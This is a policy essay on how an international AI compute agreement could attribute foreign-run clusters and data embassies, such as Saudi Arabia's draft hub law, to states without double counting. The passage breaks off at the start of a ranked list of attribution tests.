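# Counting AI compute in foreign enclaves: how an international agreement could avoid counting a cluster twice or missing it

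## Why a foreign-run cluster has more than one claimant

Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually measured by how fast the chips can calculate. Under a compute agreement, which could be a treaty or something looser, states would declare how much compute they have or accept a limit on it. No agreement in force limits states' compute, but draft treaties exist, and anyone working on one soon has to decide which state's total a given chip belongs in.

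A cluster is a set of AI chips, in one place or networked to work together, that is large enough to count. Most chips are easy to assign to a state. If a Chinese company runs a cluster in Shanghai, it goes into China's total under any sensible rule. If the same company runs a cluster in Malaysia, it could be counted against Malaysia, the host state, where the cluster is located, or China, the operator state, where the company has its headquarters. Counting it against the host state is territorial attribution, and counting it against the operator state is operator attribution. If Malaysia uses territorial attribution and China uses operator attribution, both states count the same chips, which is double counting. If the two rules are swapped, neither state counts the chips, and they become uncounted compute.

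An enclave is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, where the law of a foreign state, called the guest state, applies by agreement with the host. The best-known form is the data embassy, in which a government keeps its own data on servers abroad. The guest state can be a third claimant to the same chips, and under one Saudi proposal the number of claimants has no obvious limit.

### What an agreement would count, and in what unit

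Building an AI system takes algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms, data and finished models are information that can be copied onto a drive, and an inspector has no good way to tell how many copies exist. Compute is easier to count because it runs on chips, and each chip is in one place at a time. Few companies design the leading chips and a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them, so there are records of how many left the factory and who bought them. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and became the industry's standard for comparison, draws up to 700 watts. Ten thousand of them need seven megawatts before cooling, enough for the electricity company to know about. Counting chips is therefore possible but not automatic, because smugglers move them, resellers lose track of them, and a few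 hundred fit in the corner of an ordinary data centre.

Chips differ too much to add up one by one. The common fix is the H100-equivalent, a unit of capacity equal to one H100. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion calculations per second on numbers written in 16 bits, a format common in training. Its older A100 manages 312 trillion, so an A100 counts as 312/989, or about 0.3155 H100-equivalents. The newer H200 has the same rating as the H100 and counts as 1. Take a hall with 6,000 H100s, 10,000 A100s and 4,000 H200s:

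6,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.3155 + 4,000 × 1 = 13,155 H100-equivalents

The hall holds twenty thousand chips and has the arithmetic speed of about thirteen thousand H100s.

That figure depends on which speed one picks. Much AI work, especially running a finished model for users, is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed. The H100 can read its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, the H200 at 4.8 and the larger version of the A100 at about 2. Converted by memory speed, the same hall comes to roughly 17,800. Neither figure is wrong, but two states that each chose their own would disagree by about a third even if both knew exactly what the hall contained, so the agreement itself has to specify the formula.

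An agreement could instead count the calculations a developer performs, rather than its capacity to perform them. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators similarly presume that an individual model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 calculations. The hall above would reach that number in about nine days at full rated speed, but real training runs fall well short of that speed, so a few weeks is more realistic. Checking how many calculations a developer has performed requires trusting or auditing someone's logs. Installed capacity stays the same when the hall is idle, and an inspector can check it by walking the aisles, so it is more practical for states to compare.

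### Territory, nationality and control

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory (territorial jurisdiction) and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad (nationality jurisdiction). The two often overlap, and neither cancels the other. When an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia can refuse a permit, cut the power or send in inspectors. The United States can do none of that in Malaysia, but it can order the company's head office to file a report or shut the cluster down, and it can punish the company at home for refusing. Each state therefore has a reasonable case both for including the chips in its own total and for leaving them to the other.

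Control is a separate question of fact about who can decide what the chips do, and the law of nationality can miss it entirely. In the *Barcelona Traction* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970, a company incorporated in Canada had supplied electricity in Spain, and most of its shareholders were Belgian. The court held that Belgium could not claim against Spain over the company's losses, because the company was Canadian wherever its owners lived. A data centre business can easily have the same kind of structure, such as a subsidiary with its head office in Ireland and a parent in the United States. The "operator state" is then Ireland if the term refers to where the body that runs the chips has its headquarters, and the United States if it refers to who controls that body. Even knowing who controls the operator may not settle who decides what the chips do, because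 a customer who has rented every chip in a building for five years chooses what they compute without owning any of them.

American export policy in late 2026 mixes all of this together. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to send these chips to any of five countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), though companies that have their headquarters in the United States are exempt. The licence turns on place and the exemption on headquarters, while the worry behind both is control, in the form of Chinese customers renting capacity. (HeadTopics is a reposting site. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also mentions new restrictions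 on access through overseas data centres, but without the list of countries.)

Four days after the rule came out, President Trump went much further and said that his government would not let American companies build data centres outside the country at all, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). That claim rests almost entirely on the companies' nationality. It is hard to reconcile with an exemption that makes building abroad easier for those same companies, and it would be rash to draft a treaty that assumes he will carry it out.

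### Enclaves in Luxembourg and Abu Dhabi

Most enclave proposals are modelled on a small arrangement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of its most important state registers, including the land and population registers, on its own servers in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government. Estonia wanted the state to keep functioning if an attack or occupation disabled its systems at home. Estonian law governs the data, but the site is still Luxembourg's territory. Embassies, contrary to popular belief, are also on the host country's territory.

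Under a compute agreement, Luxembourg would be the host state and Estonia both the guest and the operator state, so either could be assigned the servers. In practice, nobody would need to choose between them, because a set of backup servers is far too small to qualify as an AI cluster. The Estonian arrangement matters because others can use the same legal form for much larger data centers.

Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes an offer by G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, to house foreign governments' data in "digital embassies" that run on G42's infrastructure and software but under the client state's own law. G42 promotes the plan as protection against natural disasters and cybercrime, and as a way to lower costs for countries where land and energy are expensive. In January 2026 this was a sales pitch, and Semafor named no government that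 had signed. Semafor also noted that the idea is old but rare. The only existing examples it mentioned were Estonia and Monaco, which both have digital embassies in Luxembourg.

Estonia runs its own servers, but in the G42 version the client government would rent from a company based in the host state, so the United Arab Emirates would be both host and operator state. Territorial and operator attribution would both assign the cluster to the Emirates, and the client would have a claim only through its law. But if the client reserved the whole facility to train its own models, it would also decide what the chips compute, and its rivals would have good reason to ask why none of that capacity appeared in its total.

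### The three Saudi hubs

Saudi Arabia has gone furthest towards a general law on enclaves. In April 2025 its regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST, 2025), opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law. The draft defines a "hub" as either a standalone data centre or a physically isolated and clearly demarcated section of one (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). Two halls in the same building could therefore have different guest states, with a third under ordinary Saudi law, so a declaration that listed whole buildings would be too coarse for an accurate count.

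Despite its title, the draft is mainly about data. *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, a 2025 briefing by the law firm CMS, points out that the body of the text never uses the term "AI" and refers instead to "advanced technologies". The drafters were working out whose courts and regulators have authority over what a data centre hosts, not whose chips it contains. The table sets out the three kinds of hub. Its last column is an inference from the other two and is not in the draft.

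| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | States that could claim the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The guest state's government | The guest state's | Saudi Arabia; the guest state |
| Extended | A private operator | The guest state's | Saudi Arabia; the guest state; the operator's home state |
| Virtual | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | For customers' content, the law of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | Saudi Arabia; the home state of any foreign parent company; each customer's state |

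The private hub in Saudi Arabia's draft AI law would make an arrangement like Estonia's available under general law. A foreign government would sign a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia, manage the hub and have sole use of it, and its staff would get immunities resembling those of diplomats. Like Estonia's premises in Luxembourg, the hub would be legally protected against entry by the host's officials, though Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) notes an exception for emergencies. Because the guest state is also the operator state, there are two claimants, Saudi Arabia and the guest. If the guest government hired a contractor from a third state to run the machines, that state might also have a claim.

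An extended hub involves that third state from the start. A company hosts data and services for itself or its subscribers under the law of a guest state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. The company also needs its own agreement and approval from a Saudi authority. Suppose an American cloud company runs an extended hub under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and France, and the hub is the hall of 13,155 H100-equivalents from the example above. Saudi Arabia can claim the chips because they are on its soil, France because its law governs the hub, and the United States because the company is American. If all three count the chips, the world total includes 39,465 H100-equivalents when only 13,155 exist. If each state decides that another has a stronger link to the chips, none of them are counted.

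A hub could involve three states if its operator comes from neither the host nor the guest state. The published accounts of the draft mention no requirement that the operator come from the guest state. However, the guest government must guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant law and with international best practice, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, and a government may not want to vouch for a company it cannot discipline at home. The guest and operator states will therefore probably often be the same. But many European governments already buy cloud services from American companies, and one of them might accept the guarantee to keep its own law in force, so a drafter should allow for the three-state case.

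Law firms differ on how clearly the draft sets out operators' rights in an extended hub. CMS found it unclear whether operators would get the same privileges as a guest government in a private hub, whereas Al Tamimi & Company read the draft as carrying over the private hub's provisions unless the parties agree otherwise. Al Tamimi & Company also note that operators remain under Saudi law outside the hub unless specifically exempted. A company with one hall inside a hub and another just outside it would therefore run identical chips under two legal systems. Only a rule based on the applicable law would separate the two halls, because attribution by operator or by territory would treat them alike.

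Such a rule fails for the virtual hub, which needs no bilateral agreement. A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia hosts its customers' content, and the law of a "designated foreign state" applies to each customer's content. That state must be the one where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. Its courts could issue binding orders about the content, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce them. Saudi Arabia keeps the right to act against hosting that it reasonably considers harmful to itself or another state.

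The foreign law applies to the content and depends on who the customer is. The same chips may serve a German bank in the morning and a Kenyan ministry in the afternoon, or both at once. If the guest state were the state whose law applies, this hub would have as many guest states as its customers have home countries, and each one's share of the chips would change by the hour. Nobody could keep national totals on that basis. The better candidates are the state where the chips are located and the state behind the provider, which may differ. The provider must be a Saudi company, but CST says that it aims the extended and virtual models at major AI and cloud companies, and a foreign one could presumably take part through a Saudi subsidiary. The operator would then be Saudi by incorporation but might be American or Chinese by control.

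Hubs can also end. The Saudi Council of Ministers could terminate an agreement to protect national security, or if Saudi Arabia no longer has diplomatic relations with the guest state. The hub's privileges would then continue for a limited time, normally 120 days for virtual hubs and whatever period the bilateral agreement specifies for private and extended hubs. After that, the foreign law would no longer apply. If chips were counted by which state's law applies, thousands of them would then pass from one state's total to another's even though they had not moved.

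These provisions come from a draft law, and the final text may well differ. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and Semafor reported in January 2026 that the law had not been enacted. In June 2026, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) still described the draft as under review, though that is a blog and weak evidence on its own. There seems to be no later report of enactment. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025) says the law would take effect sixty days after publication in the Official Gazette, so there would be some notice even if it were enacted suddenly.

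### US–China talks in December 2026

A limit on compute would mean little without the United States and China, and they have not agreed on one. At their Washington summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. Testing practices and incident alerts concern what models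 do, so neither requires a government to say how many chips it has.

Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. In Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent later said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

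The two governments did quarrel over chips that week. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new American licensing rule, and Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". A government that is using chip exports as leverage is not an obvious partner for an agreement to cap chips. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to conflict with the guardrails he announced. The guardrails may amount to something, but as of early December there is no text to judge them by.

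The next occasion is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, Florida (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump and Xi are likely to meet there for a fourth time, according to an Associated Press report of 4 December carried by the Greek outlet Dnews in *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The reports ahead of the summit mention no proposal to limit compute.

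## What each counting rule adds up to

Suppose a compute agreement has three members. H is a mid-sized state with cheap power and many foreign data centres, and A and B are rival powers whose companies run those centres. Every cluster has one host state and one operator state, so each fits in one cell of a table with a row for each host and a column for each operator. The figures here are invented and in thousands of H100-equivalents.

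| | Run by H | Run by A | Run by B | Territorial total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On H's soil | 100 | 300 | 50 | 450 |
| On A's soil | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| On B's soil | 0 | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Operator total | 100 | 2,350 | 850 | 3,300 |

Adding along a row gives a state's territorial total, and adding down a column gives its operator total. The grand total is 3,300 either way. On the diagonal (100, 2,000 and 800), the host and the operator are the same state, so both rules assign the compute to that state. The contested clusters make up the remaining 400, of which A operates 300 on H's territory and 50 on B's, and B operates 50 on H's.

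The choice of rule matters most to H, whose total is 450 by territory and 100 by operator. B's total is 850 under both rules even though it has contested clusters, because the 50 it runs in H offsets the 50 that A runs in B.

### When each state picks its own rule

If all three states follow the same rule, each chip is counted in exactly one total. If each state chooses its own rule, the sum can be too high, too low or, by luck, right.

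| Who counts what | H | A | B | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All count by territory | 450 | 2,000 | 850 | 3,300 | 0 |
| All count by operator | 100 | 2,350 | 850 | 3,300 | 0 |
| H counts by territory, A and B by operator | 450 | 2,350 | 850 | 3,650 | +350 |
| Each counts its soil and its operators abroad | 450 | 2,350 | 900 | 3,700 | +400 |
| H leaves out foreign-run sites, A and B count only their soil | 100 | 2,000 | 850 | 2,950 | −350 |
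| H and A count by operator, B by territory | 100 | 2,350 | 850 | 3,300 | 0, but two cells are wrong |

When H counts by territory while A and B count by operator, the 350 units that A and B run in H are counted twice. If every state counts both the compute on its territory and the compute its operators run abroad, all 400 contested units are counted twice. If H leaves out foreign-run sites while A and B report only compute on their own territory, no state counts the 350 units.

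The size of the error follows from one piece of arithmetic. For each cell of the table, take the chips in it and multiply them by the number of states that count them, minus one:

error = sum over all cells of (chips in the cell) × (number of states counting them − 1)

If exactly one state counts a cell, the cell adds no error. If two states count it, the error rises by the cell's full size, and if no state does, the error falls by that amount. When only the host and operator can claim cells, the error in this example can't exceed 400 in either direction, because the contested cells add up to 400.

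In the last line of the table, H and A count by operator and B counts by territory. The sum is 3,300, which is the true total, but the 50 that A runs in B are counted twice and the 50 that B runs in H are not counted at all. Three states choosing between two rules can combine them in eight ways. Four of these add up to 3,300, but two of those four count some compute twice and miss some. A sum that matches the true total is therefore weak evidence that the counting is right, and anyone checking it would have to compare clusters one at a time.

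The error can exceed 400 thousand H100-equivalents if an enclave's guest state also counts the compute there. If the 50 thousand that B runs in H are in an extended hub under the law of a fourth state, G, and B, H and G all count them, the cell adds 100 thousand to the error instead of 50 thousand. G's total would then include 50 thousand H100-equivalents even though G has no data centre on its soil and no company that runs one.

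### Ceilings, ratios and trends

Whether these errors matter depends on what the agreement does with the totals. Suppose it sets A's ceiling at 2,200. By territory A has 2,000 and can build more. By operator it has 2,350 and is in breach, with exactly the same chips. If A counts only its soil and H leaves out foreign-run sites, the 300 that A runs in H fall under no ceiling, and A could install another million there without using up any of its allowance. (That is also an obvious way to cheat, but the gap is there even if nobody means to use it.)

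Double counting has the reverse effect. If H has a ceiling of 400 and counts by territory, it is 50 over the limit even though it runs only 100 itself, and A counts 300 of the same chips against its own allowance. An agreement might do this deliberately, by setting one ceiling for the place and another for the operator, and then both counts are legitimate as long as nobody adds them together. If there is only one kind of ceiling, double counting is a mistake, but missing compute is probably a worse one, because nobody is likely to complain about chips that count against no one, whereas a state that loses room to double counting has good reason to.

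The ratio between two rivals can depend on the counting rule even when every chip is counted exactly once. Suppose A and B agree that A may have at most 2.5 times as much compute as B. A complies if compute is counted by territory (2,000 to 850, or 2.35) but not if it is counted by operator (2,350 to 850, or 2.76). If each country counts both the compute on its soil and its operators' compute abroad, the ratio is 2.61, which matches neither rule. The grand total doesn't reveal the problem, because it is 3,300 whether everyone counts by territory or everyone counts by operator.

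Growth rates can be right even when totals are wrong, as long as the contested share of chips stays the same. If the number of chips in every cell doubles, a total that is 11% too high doubles as well. But suppose that next year A's companies install another 300 in H and nothing else changes. The true total grows by 9%, from 3,300 to 3,600. If H counts by territory and A by operator, the declared total rises by 16%, from 3,650 to 4,250. If neither counts the new chips, the declared total stays at 2,950 and shows no growth. A state that changes its rule also creates a false trend. If H switched from territory to operator while A and B stayed with operator, the declared total would fall by nearly 10% even though the number of chips had not changed.

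An overcount of 350 on 3,300 would hardly alter a picture of global growth over several years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace the overcount equals about one month of growth. It would matter much more for a single host state like H, whose total can be 450 or 100 depending on the counting rule.

Missing data distort totals in the same way as missing declarations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) tracked the locations of the largest AI machines and found that China's share of their performance rose from about 20% in early 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, then fell to around 15% by March 2025. The paper does not settle whether the rise was real or came from patchy coverage in its dataset.

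### How much is contested outside the United States

The figures in the table above are made up. The most direct attempt to find out how large the contested cells really are is *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), in which Richardson, Yi and colleagues recorded the host country and, where they could find it, the operator's nationality for 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They wanted to know which governments could use a company's nationality to reach data centres abroad, and a drafter needs the same information to fill in the table.

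The researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, one standard question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. Where that gave nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They then reviewed the sources by hand and recorded 26 variables for each project. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. The resulting dataset covers existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. Chip counts are public for few projects, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute.

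| Operator of projects outside the US | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company (Chinese companies excluded) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run 18% of the projects but account for 48% of the investment, because they run most of the expensive ones. Their share of investment is higher still among projects that the sources described as having AI uses. Companies from third countries such as France run about one project in eight, but these projects are so small that their share of investment rounds to zero.

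Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-run share at about 53% of investment, which seems to combine the American 48% and the Chinese 5%. But only about 1% of investment is in projects that Chinese companies run abroad. Most of the Chinese share is inside China, where the operator is domestic. So the confirmed contested share is closer to 49%, about 15% is domestic, and the operators of the rest are unidentified. If all of those operators were foreign, the contested share would be 85%.

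The biggest weakness is that over half of the projects have no identified operator, partly because some are still plans and nobody has announced who will run them. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about three quarters of investment, and Richardson and colleagues take this as a sign that 48% may be too low. They may be right, but the unidentified projects probably include a larger share of domestic operators than the identified ones. The researchers began with a list of well-known cloud companies, and a project run by Microsoft is much more likely to make the news than one run by a local firm.

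There are other reasons for caution. The standard question asked specifically about partnerships with large companies, which may have brought in more foreign operators than a random sample would. Building costs differ between countries, and announced spending doesn't measure installed chips. Projects in China are underrepresented because little about them is public. Richardson and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026 but stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Still, even if the 48% is off by a third in either direction, the contested cells are too big for an agreement to ignore.

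Most countries in the sample where American or Chinese companies operate have companies from only one of the two. Only five have both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. A host like H, where two rivals run clusters, is therefore unusual, but one of the five, Saudi Arabia, has drafted a general law for enclaves.

### From half of foreign data centres to a share of the world

To extend their analysis from foreign projects to global compute, Richardson and colleagues use an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. That leaves 46% abroad. If American companies run 48% of that, then about 22% of the world's compute is abroad but run by American companies. Adding 54% and 22%, the researchers conclude that the United States could claim jurisdiction over roughly 76% of global capacity.

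In the table's terms, 76% is the share of the world's AI compute that the United States would report if it counted both its soil and its operators abroad. If every other state still counted its own soil, their totals would come to 46%, and the reported world total would be 122% of the actual amount. The 76% is a reasonable estimate of how far American law might reach, but it would be a bad figure to put in a column of national totals.

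The 22% may also be too high for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that about 75% of the performance of AI supercomputers was in the United States in March 2025 and about 15% in China, which leaves about 10% everywhere else. If foreign companies run almost nothing in those two countries, the contested share of these machines is at most about a tenth of the world total. The paper's figures cover only AI supercomputers that researchers could find, while Synergy's estimate covers large data centres of all kinds. These sources can only place the contested share roughly between a few percent and a fifth of world compute, though it must be well over half in some host states.

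### The Oxford counts of cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, counts cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres near a particular city. It covers six big providers, three American and three Chinese, whose websites list where customers can rent chips. As of October 2023, these providers had 187 regions, of which 101 offered the Nvidia chips most useful for AI. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States 22.

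This does not show that China had more AI compute. Eight of the American regions offered the H100, then the best chip on the market, and no Chinese region did. Each region also counts as one, whether it has 500 chips or 50,000. The researchers counted Hong Kong's 3 regions separately from China's because Hong Kong's legal system is partly separate. An agreement that counts by territory would also have to decide whether to count Hong Kong as part of China.

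A follow-up, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), splits the question of who has compute into three: whose territory it is on, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the chip vendor. The first two are the rows and columns of the table. The paper extends the census to nine providers, three of them European, that together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 regions with AI chips in the census, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies run 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

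Together, the two counts give a minimum for the contested cells, the regions with a foreign operator. American companies run 87 regions, and the United States has only 26 regions in total, so at least 61 of the American-run regions are abroad. By the same reasoning, at least 17 of the Chinese companies' regions are outside China. At least 78 of the 132 regions (59%) therefore have a foreign operator. The number would fall slightly if Hong Kong counted as part of China. In the EU, at least 21 of the 27 regions have a non-European operator. The census leaves out smaller local providers, which Hawkins and colleagues say may add meaningfully to their home countries' capacity, so the share across all providers is probably lower.

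The choice of rule also changes the ratio between the United States and China. The United States leads by 1.2 to 1 if regions are counted by location and by 2.2 to 1 if they are counted by provider. Measured by the performance of AI supercomputers on each country's soil, its lead is about 5 to 1. An agreement based on parity between the two countries would mean something quite different in each case.

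Counting by chip vendor is hardly an option, because it would put almost all of the world's AI compute in the American total, including clusters in China that the United States has spent years trying to prevent. Most chips in the census came from Nvidia, and Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose hardware they could identify. The vendor's nationality matters for export controls, which apply before a chip is installed, but it is a poor guide to who can use the chip afterwards.

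Host states also influence which column their clusters fall into. In *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2023) compared explanations for why third countries end up with American or Chinese cloud data centres, and concluded that economic forces and the countries' own strategic interests matter more than pressure from the two powers. If so, the contested cells could change when host governments change their minds, and an agreement could not treat today's pattern as fixed.

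### Newer data on who owns the chips

The pattern has very likely shifted since 2024. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted more government-backed AI infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, with investment concentrated in the Middle East and East Asia. The 775-project study cannot show how many of these newer projects foreign companies will run.

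The research organisation Epoch AI has more recent figures on who owns chips. It estimates ownership in H100-equivalents, which are much closer to what an agreement would need than dollars or regions. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, more than the three invented states combined.

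These column totals are not enough to work out the individual cells of the table. The American 71% is close to the 75% of supercomputer performance on American soil, but similar totals can include different clusters, as B's two totals of 850 show. Ownership is also only a rough guide to who operates or uses a cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies, and that a significant minority of the world's compute belongs to "Other" owners, whom the data do not identify.

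The number of chips ever made is currently too uncertain for an agreement to catch double counting by comparing it with the sum of national totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. Stanford HAI's figure is 17.1 million. An overcount of 11%, as in the example where H counts by territory and its neighbours count by operator, would be too small to detect given that range.

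The 775-project study records hosts and operators but measures dollars, the Oxford census records hosts and operators but counts regions, and Epoch AI counts chips but sorts them only by owner. Every cloud company knows how many chips it has in each region, but when Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten policy, research and cloud industry experts for these numbers in 2023 and 2024, none was willing or able to give a figure. The companies treat the numbers as highly confidential, so a compute agreement would have to oblige them to tell at least one government.

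## Choosing the one state a cluster counts against

A government that gets a cloud company's chip numbers still has to know which of those chips belong in its own total. An agreement can settle that by assigning every cluster to exactly one state. Many rules would do this, but they differ in the evidence they require and the states they burden, and some assign clusters to states with little practical power over them.

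The table compares six rules. "Favours" means that the rule lowers a state's total, which is an advantage under a ceiling. (If an agreement handed out votes or chip purchases in proportion to compute, the same states would want the opposite.)

| The cluster counts against | Evidence needed | Who can enforce | Favours | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host state, where the chips stand | An address and a site visit | The host | States whose companies build abroad | An enclave that the host's officials may not enter |
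| The state where the operator has its headquarters | Company registers, the location of senior management | The headquarters state, through the company | Hosts of foreign-run data centres | A subsidiary with a head office in a third state |
| The state of whoever ultimately controls the operator | Share registers, voting agreements, rights to appoint directors | The controller's state, through the parent company | Hosts, and states where foreign groups keep subsidiaries | A 50–50 joint venture between companies from two states |
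| The state of the chips' legal owner | Purchase contracts and leases | The owner's state, if the owner can recall the chips | States whose companies lease chips from foreigners | A financing company that owns the chips and has no staff |
| The state of the main user over a set period | Customer contracts, usage logs | The user's state, but only over the user | States that sell cloud services | A shared cloud with thousands of customers |
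| A state that the claimants name for the site | One document filed with the treaty body | The named state, with whatever help the others promise | The better negotiator | Claimants who cannot agree |

### Host or operator

The case for counting a cluster against the state where it is located is that this host can cut the electricity and admit inspectors. Many proposed ways of checking what chips do also require equipment on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, two of which use devices outside the chips: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. Someone has to install these devices and protect them from tampering, and the host normally decides who may enter the country to do it.

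Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the same power as a risk for the United States. A host government may have legal authority to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and it gains leverage because moving a data centre is expensive. A treaty drafter can read that as an argument for territorial attribution, since the state that can put pressure on the operator is a sensible one to hold responsible for the cluster.

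The case for counting a cluster against its operator's home state is that the operator has the records and can usually cut off a customer's access from another continent. The home state can also make the operator report on its clusters in every country at once. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that governments use cloud companies to keep records, check on their customers and act against violations.

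*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. If so, an American-run cluster in Malaysia adds to American power, which a count by territory would miss. But Egan also wants safeguards so that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not overtake the United States in compute, even as American companies help to build data centres there. That worry makes little sense unless compute on Gulf soil counts at least partly as the Gulf states' own.

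The choice depends largely on what the drafter expects to go wrong. If the host state and the operator's home state fall out, the host has the building and could seize the chips, though it might struggle to run them without the operator's software and spare parts. If a company secretly trains a forbidden model while both governments are on good terms, its home state is better placed to find out. Counting by territory seems safer for a treaty between rivals that must survive a crisis, but it has a serious weakness when some hosts stay outside the agreement.

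The invented figures from the previous section show how much compute a territorial count can miss when a host state does not join. Suppose that A and B join and H does not. If the members count by territory, they report 2,850 thousand of the 3,300 thousand H100-equivalents, because they leave out everything in H, including the 350 thousand that A and B run there. If they count by operator, they report 3,200 thousand and miss only H's own 100 thousand. A member could therefore escape a territorial ceiling by building in a state that never signed.

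### Control, ownership and use

Because a subsidiary and its parent can have their headquarters in different states, a control test has to define control. Suppose an American parent holds 60% of an Irish holding company, which holds 60% of the company that runs a cluster. The parent is entitled to only 36% of the operator's profits (0.6 × 0.6), but it wins every vote at both levels. If the test is majority voting power, the whole cluster counts against the United States.

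If two companies each hold half the votes in a joint venture, neither has a majority, so the test doesn't identify a state. A drafter could count half the chips toward each state's total. The combined total would still be right, but neither state could order the cluster to shut down without the other's consent, and each would have reason to wait for the other to deal with a violation.

Legal ownership of the chips is easy to prove but is often a poor guide to who runs them. An operator can sell its chips to a finance company and lease them back without changing the hardware. If the finance company is in another state, the sale moves the cluster into that state's total. Ownership is therefore probably the weakest of the six rules, although it suits companies that buy and run their own chips.

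The main user is the most relevant party and the hardest to identify. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an interview recorded in January 2025, Heim pointed out that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used from anywhere with a network connection. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said in the same discussion that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. A count by territory or operator would add the chips ByteDance rents from them to some other state's total, not China's.

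But customers come and go, resell capacity to each other and work through subsidiaries. Finding the main user means opening the operator's closely guarded contracts and logs. The rule works only for large, long reservations, such as one customer reserving more than half of a cluster for at least a year, and not for ordinary shared clouds.

### Putting the tests in order

No test has to handle every case if the agreement lists several and says which comes first. Tax treaties use a list of this kind for people with homes in two countries. The drafter applies the tests in order and stops at the first one that produces a single state. One possible list is:

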